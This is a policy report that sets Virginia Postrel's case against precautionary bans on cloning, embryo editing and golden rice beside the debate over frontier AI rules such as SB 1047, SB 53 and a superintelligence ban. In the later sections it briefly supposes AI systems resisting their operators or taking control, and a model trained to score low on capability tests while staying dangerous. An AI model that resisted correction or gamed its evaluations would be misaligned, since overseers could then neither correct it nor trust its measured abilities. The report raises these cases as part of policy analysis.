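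House Democrats left the rider out of a draft budget in 2019, then allowed it back in. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) quotes Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, complaining that it "amounted to a blanket denial" regardless of the merits of a particular case. Her colleague Sanford Bishop accepted it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted.

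Postrel had asked for restrictions that expire, and this one expires every year, but a time limit alone does not make a rule responsive to evidence. Congress keeps renewing the restriction, and because the FDA may not look at applications, the agency can't gather the evidence that might change anyone's mind.

The comparison supports Postrel's objection to prohibition, but the British alternative is hardly what she means by dynamism. Parliament debated the subject for years, a central agency decides who may have the treatment, and a single clinic provides it. She would call much of this technocratic. The benefit is also modest so far, since embryo testing, which is legal in America, led to 18 births in the same Newcastle programme.

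### What delay costs: golden rice

Two economists have tried to estimate the harm from delaying a genetically engineered crop, golden rice, but no comparable estimate exists for the rider's harm to American families. Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of the vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) studied why India had not approved golden rice.

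Wesseler and Zilberman used a real option model, which treats approval as a decision that a government can postpone but not easily reverse. In such a model, waiting makes sense even when the expected benefits are somewhat larger than the expected costs, because new information may arrive. They calculated from the rice's estimated benefits that the government must have had in mind costs of at least $199 million a year for about a decade to justify waiting. They put the health loss over that time at roughly 1.4 million life years, a measure that counts years of disability as well as early deaths.

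The $199 million is how large the government's worries would need to have been, in dollars, if it was acting rationally and nothing else held the rice back. It is not a measured loss, although Reason presented this as an attempt to estimate "exactly how much it's cost". The model also assumes that golden rice was available from early 2000. The first strain contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. At about that time, varieties suited to Indian conditions still looked five to seven years from release. Some of the lost life years were therefore due to the time plant breeding took, not to regulation. The health benefits are forecasts that depend on how many people would have grown and eaten the rice.

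In *Golden rice no progress to be seen*, a reply to such concerns, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained their main conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Their total is probably too high, but even a tenth of it would be a large harm. The Philippines approved golden rice for planting in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024.

### Gene-edited embryos

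The clearest case for restraint came from China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child followed. He Jiankui said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, but there is no proof that the editing worked. Fertility doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's infection from reaching his child. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. In January 2026 he described the three children as healthy, but nobody has independently examined them, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times.

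Later experiments showed how much risk the editing had posed to the children. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a gene for inherited blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome. Egli's newer work uses base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter. His group announced in June 2026 that it had changed two well-studied genes in human embryos without that kind of damage, and published the study in Nature in September. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with a mix of altered and unaltered cells, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

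Mosaics are hard to rule out because testing a few cells from an embryo does not prove the rest are correct, and testing all of them destroys the embryo. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) calls this a major unresolved obstacle. Kass's objection that cloning is an experiment on children therefore applies to editing too. The medical need is also small. Two carriers of cystic fibrosis have a 75% chance of a child without the disease at each conception, and embryo testing can find the healthy embryos. A couple's embryos would all be affected only very rarely.

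No country's law explicitly permits editing embryos for a pregnancy. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew guidelines on the subject in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patients objected, and a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. But editing a patient's body cells, which makes changes that the patient's children do not inherit, has moved quickly. The FDA approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell anaemia in 2023, and in 2025 doctors treated a baby's potentially fatal disease with a base editor made for that child. A limit on heritable changes, like the one Annas and his colleagues proposed, evidently did not have to stop other kinds of gene editing.

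### Human cloning as a precedent for slowing AI

Postrel's readers conclude from this history that bans on research do harm, while some advocates of slowing AI conclude that restraint is possible. Max Tegmark, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. He told an interviewer that people discussed human cloning in the 1970s and found it disgusting, and that "it got super stigmatized and eventually banned". He concluded, "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025).

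Much of this is inaccurate. People argued about cloning in the 1970s, but nobody could clone a mammal from an adult cell until Dolly, so there was nothing to stop then. By 2005 more than thirty countries had banned all human cloning, but the United States, where Tegmark works, had not. It is also unclear who would pay for the million clones he imagines selling, since each would need a woman to carry it and about twenty years to grow up.

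Katja Grace (2022) makes a more careful claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She lists human cloning and genetic manipulation among the technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics, and says this happened "without explicit coordination" between countries. She does not say that all such restraint was wise. Her list also includes vaccines against strep A, which the FDA kept out of human trials for about three decades while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Postrel could use that example to support her own case.

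Grace is right that no treaty was needed. Her claim that cloning is economically valuable is weaker, and the reasons for the restraint matter if anyone is to repeat it. Law can't be the whole explanation, because no verified cloned baby has appeared even in places with no ban. Professional norms can't be either, because scientists also had an informal moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancies, and He Jiankui broke it six years after the invention of CRISPR. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby in the nearly thirty years since Dolly, though some people were willing to try. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

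The most likely difference between embryo editing and cloning is technical. Editing an embryo takes widely sold materials and ordinary IVF, whereas cloning a baby would take many eggs, many surrogate mothers and many failed pregnancies. When a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, it put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates and got two live infants. Its attempts with adult cells also led to two births, but both infants died.

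Demand also affects what gets cloned. Companies clone dogs for about $50,000 each, and polo players ride cloned ponies, because some owners want a copy of a particular animal and will accept the failures. Few people want a copy of a human being that badly, and infertile couples have easier ways to have children. Human cloning looks rather like eating sand, which Grace mentions elsewhere in her essay as something the whole world avoids because hardly anyone would gain from it.

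Still, stigma must have helped to keep human cloning difficult, because it kept skilled scientists and investors away. Stigma is now doing less to keep them away from embryo editing. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for traits including height and intelligence, will help pay for Egli's next experiments. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that a New York startup, Origin Genomics, aims to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

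## How the arguments are applied to AI, and where the comparison is disputed

### Postrel's own comments on AI

Postrel has discussed AI mostly in terms of work and culture. In March 2024 she told Brink Lindsey (2024), in *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, that it would probably make many white-collar jobs obsolete. Her example was the people who write the endless press releases she gets by email. She pictures a typical one as a young psychology graduate who writes reasonably well and will soon be out of a job.

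In her 2025 essay *AI Slop and Human Play*, she compares the flood of careless text and video that people now make with AI to spam, which came close to making email useless around 2000 until filters improved. She suspects that AI agents will filter out the slop too. The response to spam was resilience in Wildavsky's sense, since people found a remedy after the nuisance appeared. But spam is an easy case for resilience, because it did little lasting damage in the meantime.

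In August 2026 Postrel and Lindsey discussed whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor (Lindsey 2026, *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*). Postrel expects winners and losers, and doesn't think the effects will "all be skewed one way or the other". She thinks most people who fear AI are simply afraid of losing their jobs and failing to pay the mortgage, as the original Luddites feared for their livelihoods. She also blames some of the gloom on journalists, whose own trade has been shrinking for at least 25 years. She says that if AI had arrived around 1970, Americans would have judged it by the growth they had seen since World War II.

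That conversation does not cover catastrophic risk or laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But Postrel has taken an interest in such laws. The first guest on her podcast, in September 2024, was Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation. The notes to *Dean Ball on AI regulation* link to his criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Ball wrote that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development". Hosting Ball does not show that Postrel agrees with him, and it is mainly others who have compared her biotechnology arguments with frontier AI in detail.

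### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, has done much to bring Postrel's ideas into technology policy. In R Street Institute's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he names her book *The Future and Its Enemies* as the one that most shaped his conception of the future. He calls his own approach permissionless innovation, which is also the title of his 2014 book. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies, and governments should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

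Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop something, but he accepts that they might sometimes meet it. Supporters of a weak precautionary principle could agree with his wording and differ only about how much evidence is enough, which is most of the dispute over AI.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy and deeply immoral, and says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. This is Postrel's argument about Herbie on a much larger scale. Andreessen lists her among the people whose work he says will turn readers into techno-optimists.

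Postrel's dynamism differs somewhat from Andreessen's, however. Asked about the tech right in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (Kabaservice, 2025), she said that "American dynamism", as Andreessen's firm uses the phrase, means technology for national security and law enforcement. She describes her own dynamism as a kind of liberalism centred on learning. Andreessen's manifesto dismisses "tech ethics" and "risk management" as parts of a campaign to demoralise society, whereas someone who wants society to learn from criticism should be slower to dismiss the critics.

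Other writers make a more measured case for waiting. Andreessen's firm, a16z, complains in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that even narrow proposals become proxy battles over every anxiety about technology. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, grants that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, but wants lawmakers to ask "where the risk attaches" before they regulate AI as such. Some lawyers would leave most of the law to judges, who can develop it case by case as disputes arise. This approach has worked well for many technologies, but it requires an injured person to bring the case and a defendant who can pay.

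Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes from frontier models would have reasons to expand until it regulated everyday uses of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that people were worse off after the agricultural revolution than before it, and that he shares some of the worry about AI. But his larger concern is that in trying to control AI, we will "lock ourselves in" to a bad course.

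### Toner's essay and Manheim's reply

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, read Postrel's book on Thierer's recommendation. Critics of the AI safety movement often called its members hostile to technology or afraid of risk. Toner thought both criticisms were wrong, because many members are early adopters who admire the industrial revolution, and many like bets with a small chance of an enormous payoff. She concluded that the critics really object to the movement's taste for central control, which Postrel had already named.

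Toner's main example of stasism is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed, but a black one would destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom concludes that reliable protection against some black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Toner replies that if black balls exist, we are probably doomed anyway. She suspects that many dangerous technologies are only grey, and that how dangerous they are depends on how society handles them. She also suspects that people who treat them all as black overlook how much harm the surveillance would do.

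Toner also considers it stasist to assume that having fewer leading AI projects, ideally only one, would be better. The reasoning behind that assumption is that a few projects could more easily agree to slow down and would be easier for governments to monitor. She applies the same label to nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI in few hands, and to the 2023 push to require developers to get a licence before training frontier models. That August, she helped run two workshops on licensing, whose conclusion was that licensing was not feasible, at least at that time.

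But Toner does not conclude that the AI safety movement is wrong about the danger. AI systems might take control from people, a small group might use AI to seize power and keep it, or people might gradually hand over their decisions until they can no longer steer events. Any of these would end the open future that Postrel wants. Toner's argument depends on treating human agency as part of dynamism, so an economy in which machines invent and trade while people look on would not count as dynamic. She admits that Postrel doesn't write about this directly, though the idea fits a theory built on people acting on their own knowledge.

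Toner accepts that she has no full solution, but she matches several policies to Postrel's five rules. Transparency about AI development helps people act on what they know, criticise, and hold companies to their commitments. Outside auditors can help enforce those commitments. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, allow many people to do research and testing, but she would still put some precautionary delay before the release of the most capable ones. The five rules don't cover how long that delay should be or what should end it. The dynamist vocabulary helps Toner identify the drawbacks of control, but she has to judge the danger by other means.

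A week later David Manheim published a reply, *The Fragility of Naive Dynamism*. He agrees with much of Toner's essay but thinks that she and Postrel take for granted the stability that trial and error needs. He argues from game theory that people who play the same game repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because they come to know the rules and what the other players are likely to do. If a new technology keeps changing the payoffs, they learn little from past rounds and may not even know which game they are in. Enforceable promises and competing local rules, both of which Postrel wants, therefore take time to develop.

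Postrel's own example of the Turkish fishermen supports him. They needed more than a decade to work out their rota, even though the fishing grounds didn't move. They would have had much more trouble if their boats had doubled in power every year.

Manheim would treat different kinds of progress differently. More housing, energy and transport change life in fairly predictable ways, and he wants to remove many of the barriers to building them. Smarter-than-human AI could change society in many unpredictable ways at once, so he wants people to decide collectively whether to build it, rather than leave the decision to the least cautious developers. He doesn't explain how they would decide, and Postrel's 1986 objection to Al Gore would be a good reply. She distrusted Gore's "we" because it turned many separate choices into a single choice for a panel to make. Her objection is weaker if the technology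 will affect everyone whatever they choose.

### Four tests for the comparison

Toner and Manheim disagree with Thierer and Andreessen largely about what kind of technology AI is. The biotechnology disputes suggest four ways to test this: whether people can correct errors, who suffers from them, whether lawmakers can revise a rule, and whether they can stop a dangerous use without restricting the whole technique. These tests and the judgements that follow are this report's own, not Postrel's or Toner's.

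Many errors in AI are easy to correct. If a company runs a chatbot on its own computers, it can change the model or switch it off. It cannot recall an open model once people have copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A system capable of resisting its operators would be harder still to correct. Stock defended a gradual approach to reproductive technology on the ground that it could not kill huge numbers of bystanders at once, and nobody can say that as confidently of frontier AI. Postrel's learning process depends on small failures coming first and resembling the large ones closely enough to teach people how to prevent them. It would not work if the first serious failure were one people could not recover from.

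Both biotechnology and AI can harm people who did not consent to the risk. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts the risk of a bad dinner, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a terrorist started with AI's help did not choose that risk. Competition will not necessarily remove the danger, because customers may prefer a model that makes such an attack easier if it is also better at ordinary work. Liability would give developers a reason to reduce the danger, but no company could pay for the worst outcomes. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as the patients Postrel describes, and AI might find cures for some of them. So neither the lack of consent nor the freedom of developers and users can settle whether to restrict the technology.

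A rule's age matters more for AI than it did for cloning because AI changes so fast. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains how such thresholds become outdated. Better training methods might let a developer reach dangerous capabilities below the computing threshold, and a model might escape the law because it no longer costs enough to train. This is a better argument for revisable rules than for no rules. Postrel complained that the 2001 cloning bill could not adapt to new information, but an outdated AI law would be more likely to miss a danger than to forbid something harmless.

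Separating dangerous uses from the general technique is the hardest test for these arguments. Stout's question about where the risk attaches suggests regulating fraud, weapons or medical advice rather than the models. That works when someone can control the use. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests and refuse them, but it cannot do this for copies that other people run. Kass wanted to ban the creation of cloned embryos in the laboratory because moving one to a womb was comparatively simple and private. His reasoning suits open AI models better than it suited cloning, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips in a large data centre, while copying the finished model takes only a hard drive. But a rule that applies only to the most capable models restricts much less than a ban on AI would, just as a ban on cloned pregnancies would have restricted less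 than a ban on nucleus transfer.

### A disclosure law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

SB 53 fits Postrel's five rules fairly well. Each company writes its own framework, so companies can try different methods, and outsiders can compare and criticise them. Nobody needs a licence to train a model. The law is less general than contract law because it singles out companies by revenue and computing power, but those are the companies whose failures could do the most harm.

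The weakness is in what happens after disclosure. A company can publish a poor framework and follow it. California caps the fine at $1 million per violation, according to Project Liberty, and a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the commitment is not very enforceable. Incident reports help people learn from failures they survive, but a report on the fifteenth day does not protect them from an irreversible failure.

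The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions each year, but legislators can ignore the advice, as Congress could have ignored the report it wanted on the cloning ban. Competition between states, which would fit Postrel's theory, might produce better rules. The New Republic reported that President Trump had drafted an order to cut funding to states with laws like SB 53. Supporters of a single national rule have a point, though, because frontier developers sell everywhere and cannot easily escape the strictest state, whereas the students in Postrel's university example could leave if they disliked the code.

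### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

Such a ban gives more weight to irreversible error and harm to bystanders than a disclosure law does. Unlike the 2001 cloning bill, it also has a condition for ending, but the condition is vague because the statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree. The requirement of public support could block even a safe system, and in this it resembles Annas's demand that scientists show why society needs cloning. Researchers can test safety methods on weaker models, but they may disagree about whether the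 results hold for a much stronger one, and the ban would prevent them from building one to find out. Kass saw the same difficulty with cloning and thought it was a reason never to proceed.

Lawmakers could not easily ban superintelligence as a single dangerous use and leave other AI alone, because nobody knows exactly which training run would produce it. Governments would have to limit something they can measure, such as computing power, and that might also stop harmless models. They would also need inspections in every country with enough chips, and Toner's fear of concentrated power applies to those inspections.

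The AI ban violates Postrel's rules in favour of competition and local knowledge, though only for one activity. That alone is not enough to reject it, because she accepted that there were good arguments for a temporary moratorium on cloning babies. Her evidence came from cloned animals, many of which died or were born ill. Supporters of the AI ban have to argue from weaker systems and from theory, because nobody has observed a failed superintelligence. Postrel's reasoning would permit the ban only if that evidence is strong enough, and people who have studied it closely still disagree about whether it is.

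### Limits that depend on safeguards

Another approach, between disclosure and a ban, would be for AI companies to agree on a series of capability limits for their models. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Such an agreement would put the burden of proof on the maker, as David Kessler did with breast implants. But requiring adequate safeguards is less strict than requiring proof that nothing can go wrong, so the agreement would resemble drug licensing more than the strictest forms of precaution. It would also let companies advance in stages, learn from each one and stop before the next. A pause between stages would provide some of the stability that Manheim thinks learning requires. All this assumes that the danger grows gradually and that the measure detects it.

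A good measure for the limit would be hard to find. A limit on computing power has the same weakness as the threshold in SB 1047. If the limit were based on a fixed set of tests, a company could train a model to score low on them while it remained dangerous in other ways. A measure of overall ability also doesn't measure the danger of a particular use, so the limit would restrict general ability even where the specific danger was small.

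Another difficulty with Postrel's rules is who would decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If each company judges its own, the limits won't restrain any company that is in a hurry. If the leading companies judge one another, they could use the agreement to keep out new competitors. A government agency would avoid both problems, but it would be the kind of board Postrel dislikes, one that can make people justify new ideas in advance. Independent auditors who compete for work might suit her better, provided companies can't simply choose the most lenient.
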